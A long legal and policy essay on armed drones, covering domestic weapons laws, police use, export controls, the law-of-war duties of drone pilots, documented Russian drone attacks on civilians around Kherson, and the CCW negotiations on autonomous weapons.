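Some military manuals state that only "military aircraft" may carry out attacks. The definition of that term goes back to a 1923 draft treaty that states never adopted, and it generally requires an aircraft to belong to the armed forces and carry their markings. Taken literally, it would exclude rebels' drones and many that regular armies fly, since a converted quadcopter often has no markings, and people on the ground could not read them if it did. Watkin argues that the manuals need updating and that flying an armed drone without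 combatant status is not in itself a war crime. This is persuasive, because after the Second World War states stopped treating irregular fighters as war criminals merely for fighting, and it would be strange to revive the idea for those who fly small drones.

Classifying some drones as missiles is one way to avoid the difficulty. That classification fits an FPV drone, which the ICRC already regards as a munition, but not a drone that drops a grenade and returns.

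### Private persons and companies

In the United States, section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 prohibits anyone from operating a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The maximum penalty in the U.S. Code is a civil fine of $25,000 for each violation. The FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019) defines a dangerous weapon as anything used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious injury, and mentions guns, bombs, fireworks and flamethrowers. Companies also need permission, even to fly an armed prototype.

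Section 363 covers flying an armed drone but not attaching the weapon. The Department of Justice's draft *Crime-Free and Secure Skies Act of 2022* would have made it a crime to arm a drone, even without flying it. The gap in existing law is smaller than it looks, because building a bomb without authorisation is already a serious federal crime.

Hardee and Torphy (2025), officials of the Justice Department and the FBI, correctly told the Senate that section 363 carries no more than a $25,000 fine, even for a fatal attack. But other laws carry heavier penalties, and a person who kills somebody with a drone can be charged with murder. The officials' examples include a Pennsylvania man who dropped explosives from a drone to terrorise his former girlfriend and received five years in prison, on charges that included unlawful possession of explosives. A Tennessee man who planned to attack an FBI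 office with car bombs and drones carrying incendiary devices received a life sentence for conspiracy to murder federal employees. The officials' stronger complaint is that the punishment depends on whether some other law happens to cover the conduct.

The SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025, now in the U.S. Code under *Penalties* (2025), raised the maximum sentence for knowingly using a drone to commit another felony. The maximum doubles or rises by five years, whichever adds less, so ten years becomes fifteen and three becomes six. The increase does not apply when flying the drone is the whole offence.

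The European Union's 2019 drone regulation treats explosives as dangerous cargo rather than as weapons. Its "open" category covers low-risk flights, which need no prior authorisation. Drones in this category may not carry dangerous goods, including explosives, or drop anything. An operator who wants to do either must apply for authorisation under stricter rules. Member states set the penalties, and their own weapons and explosives laws also apply. The EU's aviation rules do not cover military and police flights, so each country's law determines whether its police may arm a drone.

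### Police drones and robots

In July 2016, police in Dallas used a ground robot to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers and was holding out in a college building. After negotiations failed, they sent in the robot with an explosive charge and detonated it beside him. Section 363, passed two years later, would not have prohibited this because it applies only to aircraft.

No comparable federal rule covers ground robots, so cities have had to write their own. In 2022, San Francisco became the first city to bar its police from using robots for deadly force, according to the EFF, a digital rights group. The EFF considers that ban too narrow. It wants laws that prohibit both robots and drones from causing any bodily harm, including with pepper spray, rubber bullets or Tasers.

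By contrast, the U.S. Senate's *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Jim Justice of West Virginia introduced in April, would reaffirm section 363 but have the FAA test police drones with non-lethal weapons. The drones could carry devices that legally count as "dangerous weapons" if they were designed to incapacitate people with as little lasting injury as possible. Justice's office argues that in a hostage-taking, for example, such drones would protect officers, captives and the suspect, because an officer who is not in the line of fire has less need to shoot. But the bill covers only somebody who is actively killing or trying to kill people, so it would not cover a hostage-taker who had not yet begun to do so.

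The ACLU, a civil liberties group, had argued for a ban on armed domestic drones years earlier, partly because officers often use Tasers when they have no need to. The disagreement is largely about what a drone would replace. It will probably save lives if it replaces a rifle, but it adds force if officers would otherwise have talked, waited or walked away. The bill's narrow definition makes it more likely that drones would replace rifles, but police departments have often found new uses for equipment bought for emergencies.

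Campus Guardian Angel, a private company in Austin, Texas, has moved faster than Congress. It keeps small drones in boxes in school corridors, and its pilots fly them remotely if a shooting begins. The drones make piercing noises, ram the attacker or spray an irritant. Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters* reported that they fired no projectiles, while Education Week (2026) describes pepper balls, so the company may have changed its design. Schools in Georgia and Florida agreed to trial programmes for autumn 2026. The pilots are company employees, not police officers, and they would use force on a person in another state whom they can see only through a camera.

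The EFF points out that the demonstrations mostly show drones hitting stationary mannequins. It also warns that a gunman who fires at a drone may hit pupils running away behind it. But a gunman shooting at a drone is at least not aiming at a child. Tests on mannequins don't show how a drone performs against someone who shoots back, and nobody has yet published evidence from a real attack.

Companies' own policies have also restrained police drones. Axon, which makes the Taser, paused work on a Taser drone for schools in 2022 after a public outcry. Skydio, a large supplier of police drones, had given the impression that it would stop the US military from arming its aircraft. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, said in June 2026 that this had been a mistake. Bry was asked about soldiers, not police officers, so his statement doesn't establish the EFF's inference that Skydio will impose no limits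 on police either. Companies can, however, drop such policies faster than a legislature can repeal a law.

### Limits on parts and exports

Existing export controls are mostly designed for larger weapons. The strictest rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting states, apply to systems that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km, far beyond what any FPV can do. In 2016 the United States led a non-binding political declaration on the "responsible export and subsequent use" of armed drones. According to Article 36 (2020), a campaign group named after the treaty provision, the declaration set out general principles and was drafted to avoid interfering with states' commercial and security interests.

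The best argument for tighter controls is that they can hinder small groups even if they don't stop governments. A government at war can buy through middlemen and pay double, but a group of twenty people cannot do this as easily. Sellers could check the identity of anyone placing an unusually large order, and serial numbers could help investigators trace parts from a wreck back to the buyer. In 2017, the UN Security Council condemned the flow of drones and their components to the Islamic State and al-Qaeda and urged states to disrupt the networks supplying these groups.

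Almost every part of a small drone is an ordinary product. Farmers, film crews and hobbyists use the same motors, batteries and cameras, and phones and toys contain similar electronics. By October 2024 Americans had registered more than 791,000 drones, according to Hardee and Torphy, and some owners never register theirs. Controls strict enough to stop a determined buyer would burden all of these people, and with looser controls resellers could still supply him.

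Evidence from the war in Ukraine mostly supports that reply. China, the main source of small-drone parts, has required export licences for some engines, sensors and radio equipment since September 2023. Ukraine has still made millions of FPVs since then. The controls may have reduced output or raised costs, but they did not prevent mass production.

That evidence concerns states, but small groups may be easier to hinder. Regulating explosives is also easier to justify than regulating drones, because most countries already license explosives, few private buyers need them, and a converted quadcopter is much less dangerous without them. Checks on explosives and on bulk orders of drones would inconvenience few people, while licensing every motor would inconvenience a great many, probably for little gain.

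## Whom may an armed drone attack, and what has happened to civilians?

In war, soldiers may use an armed drone against enemy soldiers, military objects such as army trucks, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. They may not use it against other civilians, or against enemies who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, investigators found that Russian drone pilots had repeatedly attacked people they could see were civilians. Across Ukraine, civilian deaths from short-range drones almost doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

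### What a pilot must do before impact

Suppose a drone pilot is following a white van along a road near the front. Under the rule of distinction, she may attack it only if it is a military objective, for example because it is carrying soldiers or ammunition rather than bread. Additional Protocol I requires her to do everything feasible to verify that it is a military objective, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Some doubt remains about almost every target in war, and lawyers disagree about how much of it rules out an attack, but she may not attack on a hunch that men in vans are usually soldiers.

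Suppose the van does belong to the army, and the driver parks it beside a queue outside a bakery. Under the rule of proportionality, the pilot must weigh the civilian harm she expects against the military advantage of destroying the van. The test is what she could reasonably have known, not how many people turn out to have been inside the bakery. A drone's small charge may make an attack lawful where an artillery shell would kill too many bystanders, but destroying one van would hardly justify hitting the queue.

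The pilot must also take precautions. She should wait for the van to drive on if she can. She must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Unlike a gun crew, which cannot recall a shell, she can divert an FPV drone into an empty field until the last few seconds before impact. If her drone drops munitions, she can choose not to release one.

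Live video makes these duties stricter in practice, although their wording stays the same. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, and a pilot who can watch the van for another minute can do more than a gun crew firing at map coordinates. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Deadly Drones* (2025) applies this reasoning to ambulances, which pilots should have been able to recognise from their markings with minimal effort.

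The view is often worse than this suggests. The ICRC warns that a poor picture may prevent a pilot from judging whether an attack would harm civilians, or how many. Jamming may cut the video, and the battery limits how long she can wait. She still may not guess, because the presumption of civilian status applies most obviously when she cannot see properly. An army has no legal duty to buy the best cameras, but a crew with two suitable drones should use the one with the better view if civilians may be nearby.

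The ICRC notes that crews may redirect a one-way drone that has not found its target towards an uncertain or unlawful one. A pilot with five minutes of battery left and no safe way to land a live charge may want to hit something rather than waste the drone, but the law requires her to waste it unless she finds a lawful target.

### Surrender and wounds

The ICRC points out that the ban on attacking a soldier who surrenders applies whatever technology the attacker uses. But a drone cannot take a prisoner, and the pilot's own infantry may be kilometres away.

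Some military lawyers have concluded from this that soldiers cannot surrender to an aircraft at all. According to American military logs leaked in 2010, an Apache helicopter crew in Iraq reported in 2007 that two men were trying to surrender, and a lawyer gave the crew this advice. The crew then killed both men. The advice rests on the argument that a surrender only counts if the other side can accept it. But Additional Protocol I lists being captured and clearly expressing an intention to surrender as separate grounds for protection, so a soldier does not have to be within the enemy's reach to be protected.

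The practical argument is also weaker for small drones than for helicopters, because a drone can hover over a surrendering soldier without endangering its crew. Near Bakhmut in 2023, a Russian soldier signalled his surrender to a Ukrainian drone. The drone's crew dropped him a note telling him to follow it, and he reached Ukrainian lines alive.

Not every surrender can work like this. The soldier may have to cross a minefield or come under fire from his own side, and the drone may run out of power on the way. If he picks up his rifle or runs back to his trench, he loses his protection from attack. The drone's pilot commits a crime by continuing an attack after seeing the soldier raise his hands, but not if the gesture came a second before impact and the pilot could not have noticed it.

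A wound protects a soldier from attack only if it leaves him unable to defend himself, and he must not commit a hostile act or try to escape. A soldier who limps away with his rifle is therefore still a lawful target, but an unconscious soldier is not, even if he might recover and fight again. A soldier lying still is harder to judge, because he may be dead, unconscious or pretending. The presumption in case of doubt applies to whether someone is a civilian, not to whether a soldier is incapacitated. The pilot must still do what she can to check, and a hovering drone usually gives her time.

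The UN mission documented attacks on civilians who were already lying wounded. In October 2024, a drone in Kharkiv region wounded a couple in their sixties who were gathering hay, then dropped a second munition on them as they lay on the ground. Both survived. Another man from the region pretended to be dead so that the drone above him would not attack again.

### Civilians at the controls

Civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Someone who flies an FPV drone into an army truck or uses a camera drone to correct artillery fire is plainly taking a direct part. Giving a quadcopter to a brigade or filming a bombed shopping centre for the news does not count.

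The words "for such time" are harder to apply. Suppose a teacher flies reconnaissance missions for the army at weekends. The enemy may attack her while she is flying and, on the ICRC's reading, while she is travelling to and from the launch site. When she is back in her classroom on Monday, she is protected from attack again. If she joins a unit as its regular pilot, the enemy may attack her on any day. The United States, among others, objects that the ICRC's reading lets part-time fighters regain their protection too easily.

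Troops who detect a drone may not know whether its pilot is taking part in the fighting. Faine Greenwood, a researcher on civilian drones, warned of this on an ICRC blog in 2022, soon after Ukraine's defence ministry had asked drone owners to help the army. Soldiers, journalists and aid workers were flying the same consumer models. Detection equipment could sometimes locate the pilot, usually within a mile or so of the drone, but could not show what the flight was for. Troops might then assume the pilot was an enemy and fire at that spot.

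The traditional ways for protected aircraft to identify themselves do not work well for small drones. Nobody on the ground can see a red cross painted on a 570-gram quadcopter, and no one is on board to answer a radio call. The law also forbids medical aircraft to carry equipment for gathering intelligence, yet a drone delivering blood needs a camera to navigate. Greenwood suggested common markings, electronic identification and a way for civilian pilots to file flight plans with both sides. Flight plans could help an aid agency that flies the same route every week, but a reporter rushing to film an explosion would not have time to file one.

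Soldiers need much better evidence to fire at a drone's pilot than to shoot down the drone. Seeing a common quadcopter overhead is not enough to justify firing at the pilot. If the drone turns out to belong to an aid agency, shooting it down destroys a few thousand dollars of equipment, but shelling the place where its pilot is standing may kill an aid worker.

### The attacks around Kherson

Ukraine retook Kherson in November 2022, and the Dnipro river became the front line. Russian troops have since held the opposite bank, a few kilometres from the city. From the summer of 2024, their pilots increasingly flew quadcopters across the river and dropped grenades and other munitions on people in the streets.

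Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) documents at least 45 strikes that appeared to target civilians or civilian objects in two riverside areas, the Dniprovskyi district and the suburb of Antonivka. Its researchers interviewed 59 people, including 36 survivors or witnesses, and analysed 83 videos from Telegram channels affiliated with the Russian military. In eight cases, they matched a witness's account to drone footage. Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two, was cycling to an appointment when a drone followed her for nearly 300 metres and dropped a munition beside her. According to city officials, drones killed 30 civilians and injured 483 between May and mid-December 2024. Over roughly the same period, Antonivka's population fell from 4,570 to 2,300.

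*They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the UN Human Rights Council's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, covers drone attacks in Kherson and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of the Dnipro river. The commission interviewed 91 people, examined over 300 videos and established where 124 of them had been filmed. Most of the attacks took place in daylight, and the commission found no soldiers or military equipment at the scene in the cases it investigated. It concluded that Russian forces had intentionally attacked civilians, which is a war crime, and had done so mainly to spread terror.

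The commission also found that the killings amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. Murder is a crime against humanity only if it forms part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, carried out under the policy of a state or organisation. The commission inferred such a policy from more than ten months of attacks using the same methods, the people and equipment the attacks required, and the lack of any sign that Russian authorities had tried to stop them. It also relied on Telegram posts that declared parts of the area a "red zone". One post included the words "Everything that moves will be destroyed" and a video of an attack on three civilians repairing a roof.

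These posts did not make the attacks lawful. Human Rights Watch points out that a warning may help civilians leave, but that those who stay keep their protection.

The commission linked the channels that published the posts to Russian drone units, but *Deadly Drones* notes that the UN mission could not confirm who ran the channels or whether they expressed official policy. The videos must have come from the drones' own cameras, though, so someone with access to the units' footage was supplying it.

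In May 2025 the commission said only that Russia "may" have committed a second crime against humanity, the forcible transfer of the population. By October it had firmly concluded that Russia had done so, according to Ukrinform's *Russia systematically commits war crimes against civilians in Ukraine*. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) told the General Assembly that the attacks had created a "coercive environment" that drove people from their homes. The attacks it had investigated by then covered more than 300 kilometres, according to the United Nations' *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity targeting civilian population through drone attacks* (2025).

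The commission is not a court, and Russia does not recognise it and did not answer its questions. Pilots may have mistaken civilians for soldiers in some of the attacks on cars, since the UN mission saw footage of Ukrainian soldiers using unmarked civilian vehicles and found signs that Russian soldiers did so too. Mistaken identity cannot explain the attacks on marked ambulances, or on a bus that a drone followed along its usual route before dropping a munition through the ventilation window in its roof. In October 2024, a pilot dropped a munition on a 68-year-old man in Antonivka after he got out of his car, pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands.

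The investigations overlap, so their numbers should not be added together. For example, the commission describes a September 2024 attack on a 23-year-old cyclist from Antonivka, who is probably Pavlenko. The videos are strong evidence of what pilots intended in the attacks they record, but because somebody chose which ones to publish, they cannot show what share of all Russian drone attacks hit civilians.

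Ukrainian drones have killed civilians too. By the end of April 2025, the UN mission had verified that short-range drones had killed 61 people and injured 282 in Russian-occupied territory. These were about 11 per cent of the casualties from such weapons that it had verified. Drones there hit buses, cars and ambulances, mostly around the cities of Donetsk and Horlivka. The mission found no published footage of these attacks, so it could not judge what the pilots had seen. The commission could not corroborate Russia's allegations about Ukrainian attacks in Kherson region because Russia did not cooperate.

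### The casualty counts

The most reliable figures for the whole country come from the UN mission, which counts a casualty only after verifying it. The real toll is probably higher, especially in occupied territory, which the mission cannot visit. The figures cover civilians killed or injured by short-range drones, whether or not the attack was lawful, and exclude casualties from Shaheds and other long-range drones.

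Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026) gives half-yearly civilian casualty totals from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine. UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026) and Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) give the totals for June and July 2026, each a monthly record at the time. The mission's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), published on 16 November, gives the latest monthly count.

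| Period | Civilians killed | Civilians injured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2022 – 30 April 2025 | 395 | 2,635 | *Deadly Drones* |
| January–June 2025 | 218 | 1,511 | Reuters |
| January–June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 | Reuters |
| June 2026 | 89 | 588 | UN News |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 | Frontliner |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine |

More civilians died from short-range drones in the first half of 2026 than in the first 38 months of the full-scale war. The October total was 45 per cent below July's, but one lower month does not establish a trend. Casualties from all weapons fell in Kherson region in October, and the mission thinks this may be partly due to a temporary local ceasefire around Oleshky, across the river from Kherson city.

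Across Ukraine, short-range drones caused 19 per cent of civilian casualties in October, while long-range missiles and drones caused 55 per cent. Near the front, however, short-range drones caused most of the civilian deaths and injuries in the first half of 2026. They also make it harder to help survivors. *Intensified use of short-range drones in Ukraine increases civilian casualties* (2025), from ODIHR, the human rights office of the security organisation OSCE, reports that drone attacks have hampered aid work at the front.

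### Do precise drones spare civilians?

Supporters of armed drones argue that precise weapons with small charges harm fewer bystanders than shells and bombs. This is probably true when the pilot is trying to hit only soldiers. By Ukraine's own count, its drones killed or gravely wounded more than 32,000 Russian soldiers in September 2026. According to Russian authorities' statements for October, weapons of every kind killed or injured at least 396 people in occupied territory. The comparison is rough, since each side is counting its own successes or losses, and many residents have left the front-line areas. But it suggests that an army can use drones on an enormous scale while causing far fewer civilian casualties than military ones.

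Precision means only that the munition hits what the pilot aims at. In Kherson, it allowed pilots to hit a single cyclist or bus. *Deadly Drones* finds that better targeting has not protected civilians better.

Accurate weapons have also killed large numbers of civilians in wars where armies defined their targets too broadly. The research group Drone Wars UK counted at least 943 civilians killed in 50 drone incidents in Africa between November 2021 and November 2024, according to Swissinfo's *Warfare rewired*. Ethiopian strikes killed 490 of them, many from the Amhara and Tigray regions, where the government was fighting rebels. The drones in these wars were mostly larger than those over Kherson and carried bigger bombs. According to Cora Morris, who wrote the Drone Wars UK study, the armies seemed to treat whole areas as targets, with little distinction between the fighters and civilians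 in them.

An autonomous drone could hit a vehicle very precisely and still kill the wrong people, because accurate steering does not identify who is inside. The drone would also have to detect when a lawful attack became unlawful, for instance because the vehicle had stopped beside a queue of civilians or a soldier had raised his hands. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons may be unable to recognise a surrender reliably.

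### Does the pilot's intent matter more than the technology?

Belkis Wille, who wrote Human Rights Watch's study of Kherson, told Swissinfo, "There is nothing wrong with the law." In Wille's view, drones are only a way of delivering a weapon, and the problem is that nobody enforces the rules.

The location of the attacks supports the view that intent is the main factor in civilian casualties from drones. *Killzone* (2025), a study by the Ukrainian human rights group Truth Hounds, notes that fighting along the lower Dnipro is generally lighter than elsewhere on the front, yet the area has some of the highest civilian casualties from drones. If most of these casualties were accidents, we would expect more of them where the fighting was heaviest. The high numbers are partly explained by how many civilians remain in the area, between 20 and 50 per cent of the pre-war population in many settlements.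 But given the videos and the threats, accidents are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Some of the harm may instead come from careless assumptions. About two-thirds of the civilians killed or injured by short-range drones up to April 2025 were men, compared with 50 to 55 per cent for other weapons in Kherson region. The UN mission suggests pilots may assume that men are soldiers. Another possible reason is that men spend more time outdoors, where drones usually strike, while shells also hit people in their homes. In the press release for its study, Human Rights Watch (2025) called the Kherson attacks "apparently deliberate or reckless", which allows for both intent and carelessness.

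Technology had a large effect on the number of victims. Russian troops had been across the river since late 2022 and had shelled the city, but artillery cannot follow a moving person, such as a cyclist. Short-range drones caused very few civilian casualties in 2022. The monthly number doubled in July 2024, as both armies were acquiring huge quantities of these drones. Over the year to spring 2025, the drones' reach beyond the front grew from about 10 to 30 kilometres, which exposed many more towns. Intent best explains why pilots attacked civilians, but cheap drones allowed them to do it every day and over a much wider area.

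Replacing the pilot with software would remove a person who might be cruel but who might also refuse an order. The relevant intent would then be that of the commander who chose the area and the kinds of target. A commander who wanted to obey the law could program the drone never to attack an ambulance, without the risk that a pilot would disobey out of anger or boredom. But a "red zone" order to hit any moving vehicle would be easier to program than a lawful one, because the software would not have to distinguish an army truck from a bread van. Wille warns that an army could train such a drone to kill a child as easily as to destroy a tank.

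Responsibility would also be harder to prove if a drone flew without a link to a pilot. The findings on Kherson rely heavily on video of what the pilots could see when they attacked. A drone without a link sends no video back, so investigators would have to recover its computer from the wreckage, as Ukraine says it did in Zaporizhzhia, and then find out what the commander had set it to attack.

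## Do drones that choose their own targets need new law?

Existing law already forbids commanders to send out a drone that selects its own targets unless they can expect it to attack only lawful ones. The law is much less specific about how tightly they must limit the drone's search, or who should be held responsible if the software selects a civilian bus. Most governments want a treaty to settle these questions, but the United States and Russia do not. In November 2026 the parties to the CCW agreed to spend two more years drafting an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

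### Three drones and one definition

The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons worked on a text for three years under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch and adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026. The lawyer Aurel Sari examines its definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The text defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

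An FPV drone that a pilot steers into an army truck is not an autonomous weapon, because it cannot identify or select a target. A drone with simple terminal guidance is not one either, because its pilot selected the truck and the software only completes the attack.

Suppose a crew sends a drone to patrol ten kilometres of road and attack any army truck it finds. That drone is an autonomous weapon because its software chooses which truck to attack, even though the crew chose the category of target. In den Bosch put this reading on record shortly before the group adopted the text. According to a United Nations transcript, setting a class of targets does not take a weapon outside the definition if "the system itself determines which objects to identify, select and engage".

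He distinguished such a class from a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If a surveillance drone found a column of six trucks, and the crew sent an attack drone that could only choose among those six, that drone would probably fall outside the definition. This could become a loophole if a crew called all the traffic on a road one group, or sent a drone after a column that had left an hour earlier, so that the drone found other trucks instead.

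The words "capable of" broaden the definition. In den Bosch said that the definition does not depend on what a system was designed for, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose. A drone like the Bumblebee, which can reportedly attack with or without a pilot, would therefore be an autonomous weapon even when a pilot chose all its targets. A software update could turn a guided drone into an autonomous weapon without any change to the aircraft.

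The Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia is harder to classify. If its software could only choose among the tanks and pumps of a petrol station its operators had picked, Russia could argue that the operators had determined a specific group of targets. If the software could have searched a whole city for petrol stations, the drone was an autonomous weapon, regardless of how they used it that day.

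Sari also finds it unclear which components count as part of a weapon. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, while the adopted text covers components "operating together". In den Bosch told the group that the meaning had not changed, but Sari doubts this. If one drone films a truck, a computer at a command post classifies it and another drone strikes it, all three could, on a literal reading, be parts of one autonomous weapon. States bound by Article 36 might then have to review the camera drone and the computer as well as the drone that explodes.

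### What human control would require

The expert group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft defines neither term, but the measures it lists suggest that judgement means a person assesses whether using the weapon would be lawful, and control means people can limit what the weapon does. How much of each is enough depends on the circumstances, so a drone hunting warships on the open sea would need less than one hunting trucks near a village.

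The draft applies only to autonomous weapons, so it adds no duties for the pilot of an ordinary FPV drone, who judges the target and controls the drone until impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot judges the target when she marks it, for example a truck, and no longer controls the drone once the link drops. The ordinary rule on precautions still requires her to consider what could change in the remaining seconds, such as a bus pulling up beside the truck.

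When a drone patrols a road by itself, people must do nearly all of this before launch. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. A commander might restrict the drone to armoured vehicles, on a stretch of road that civilians have left, for twenty minutes. The drone should not be able to significantly change its own instructions, for instance by learning in flight to treat vans as targets. Operators should also be able to switch it off in time, or it should destroy or disable itself. Armies will usually need the self-destruct option, because nobody can recall a drone that has no link.

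Another measure in the draft says that states "should" limit the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objects". Read literally, this would rule out targeting soldiers, who are not objects. But the word "should" makes the limit a recommendation, and the draft contains no outright ban on targeting people.

The version that states adopted in September is weaker. At a preparatory meeting a week later, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France listed what was missing, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, legal reviews of modified weapons and practical arrangements for accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute.

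In den Bosch had already cut a paragraph under which states "shall refrain from manufacturing" or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. He explained at the 3 September drafting session that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the cut but accepted it.

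The adopted report uses the phrase "control and human judgment". Italy takes this to mean control and judgment that people exercise "directly or indirectly", and Turkey stated for the record that the phrase does not require constant direct control over every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a commander who sets sensible limits and then loses contact with the drone has kept enough control. This is reasonable for a drone that attacks tanks on an empty plain, but the report gives little guidance on what limits would be enough near a town.

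### What governments and the ICRC want

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It has also asked for a ban on those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, because a commander cannot obey the rules on distinction and proportionality if he can't foresee what a weapon will do. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, area, duration and scale, and human supervisors who can step in. The ICRC's *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (October 2026) argues that governments must write these rules. Its *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published after the November conference, urges them to return to the proposed ban on weapons that target people.

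The strongest argument for new law is that it would make the rules clearer. Existing rules require commanders to take "feasible" precautions, but they were written for people who would be making decisions during the attack. Armies could interpret them differently and each still consider itself compliant. Austria warned the September meeting about this "myriad of national approaches". Agreed limits would also be easier to build into weapons now than after armies had bought hundreds of thousands of them.

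Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Brazil had made the same offer on behalf of 42 countries a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A state that is ready to negotiate doesn't necessarily support both of the ICRC's bans.

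The United States argues that the law of armed conflict already governs every weapon, including future ones. It therefore prefers to clarify how that law applies and have states share their practice voluntarily. Part of its argument is that rules written now would be based on the software of 2026 and might prohibit a later weapon that spared more civilians. Governments that ignore the existing prohibition on attacking civilians would probably ignore a new treaty too, so the treaty would mainly restrain those that already review their weapons and train their soldiers.

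Russia goes further. Its delegate told the September meeting that there were no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or bans, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. That argument deserves an answer on its merits, but the conduct of Russia's drone pilots around Kherson weakens the case for letting each state decide.

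Other military powers fall between these camps. China has for years supported a ban on some autonomous weapons, but it has defined them so narrowly that few real drones would qualify. It has, for instance, defined them as weapons that nobody can stop once they are running. India wants more discussion and opposes anything that would stigmatise the technology. Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, joined the September consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations. It does not want the group's work to become the basis for a binding treaty.

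Some researchers have argued that autonomy could make war less deadly for civilians. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that a machine feels no fear or anger and does not need to shoot first to save itself. A 2018 US paper for the expert group also discussed the humanitarian benefits of such technology. By this argument, a small drone's software could consistently decline to attack when it was less than, say, 95 per cent sure of its target, whereas a tired pilot with a failing battery might attack anyway.

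This is a good argument for some kinds of autonomy, but not against every treaty. Limits like those in the December draft would allow a drone that recognises tanks reliably. The argument also depends on the software accurately estimating how likely it is to be wrong, but the US Air Force's experimental missile-spotting program reported high confidence in a test where it was mostly wrong.

### Who answers for a mistake?

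Suppose a drone on patrol mistakes a bus for an army truck and kills eleven passengers. Human Rights Watch (2016) argues that fully autonomous weapons would create a gap in accountability. Nobody can put a program on trial. The programmer may have finished work years before the war, and the commander expected the drone to hit a truck. War crimes usually require intent, or at least awareness of a serious risk, and perhaps nobody involved had either.

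The usual reply is that responsibility stays with people. The December draft states that it "cannot be transferred to machines", which Peru praised as a major achievement, according to United Nations records. If the commander knew that the software often confused buses with trucks and sent the drone along a bus route anyway, he may be guilty of launching an indiscriminate attack. If he had good reason to trust the software, he will probably escape punishment, as would a pilot who made an honest mistake because of a dirty lens. In either case, his state must pay compensation if it broke the law of armed conflict.

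The responsibility gap is therefore smaller than the term suggests, but it exists. For example, a company might test its software only in summer, a procurement office might accept the results without question, and a commander might launch the drone in snow. If the drone then attacks the wrong target, a court might convict none of them, because each was only a little careless. In an ordinary drone attack, the pilot at least saw the target and can be questioned about it.

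New rules could help by requiring a named officer to approve the area and target list for each mission, and by requiring armies to keep a record of that approval. Investigators could start from that record when there is no video. Such rules would not make every accident a crime, nor should they. France says the expert group still has to discuss these and other practical details.

### Dignity and attacks on people

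Many supporters of a ban think it is wrong in itself for software to decide that a particular person should die. A pilot may be mistaken or cruel, but she can recognise that she is about to kill somebody, whereas a program only matches the person to a pattern.

Soldiers already die without anyone having thought about them individually. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't see who is in it, and no one chooses whom a mine kills. Being chosen as targets by a human also does not seem to have given the cyclists of Kherson any dignity. Supporters of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner at least decides to attack that trench at that moment, and that most states have banned anti-personnel mines. But states banned them mainly because civilians stepped on them, often years after the war.

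Dignity alone probably won't persuade a government that thinks these weapons would help it win, but there is also a practical argument for banning autonomous drones from targeting people. An enemy tank is a lawful target in nearly all circumstances, and software can recognise it by its shape. Whether a person is a lawful target often depends on what he is doing. Software that recognises human shapes can't reliably tell a farmer with a spade, a medic, or a soldier who has just dropped his rifle from a lawful target. The ban would stop autonomous drones from making the decisions they are most likely to get wrong.

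A rule that let drones choose only vehicles as targets would not keep them from killing people. A strike that destroys an army truck also kills its driver, even if the drone's software recognizes only vehicles. Negotiators would also have to decide whether motorcycles, which Russian infantry have used for assaults, count as vehicles. If they do, a drone could lawfully pursue a rider until he got off.

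Policing is an easier case. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons endanger at least six principles of human rights law, including the right to life. It is hard to imagine a drone that could lawfully judge by itself whether killing a suspect was the only way to protect life. But the CCW will not settle the matter, because its rules apply in armed conflict.

### Checking the target and checking the treaty

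The duty to verify targets is harder to apply to a drone that searches for them, because nobody has seen the target before launch, whereas a pilot who marks a truck has looked at it. The ICRC holds that the operator must complete the check before activating the weapon. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the operator cannot do this in full, because the duty concerns the actual object attacked, and nobody knows which object that will be until the drone has found it.

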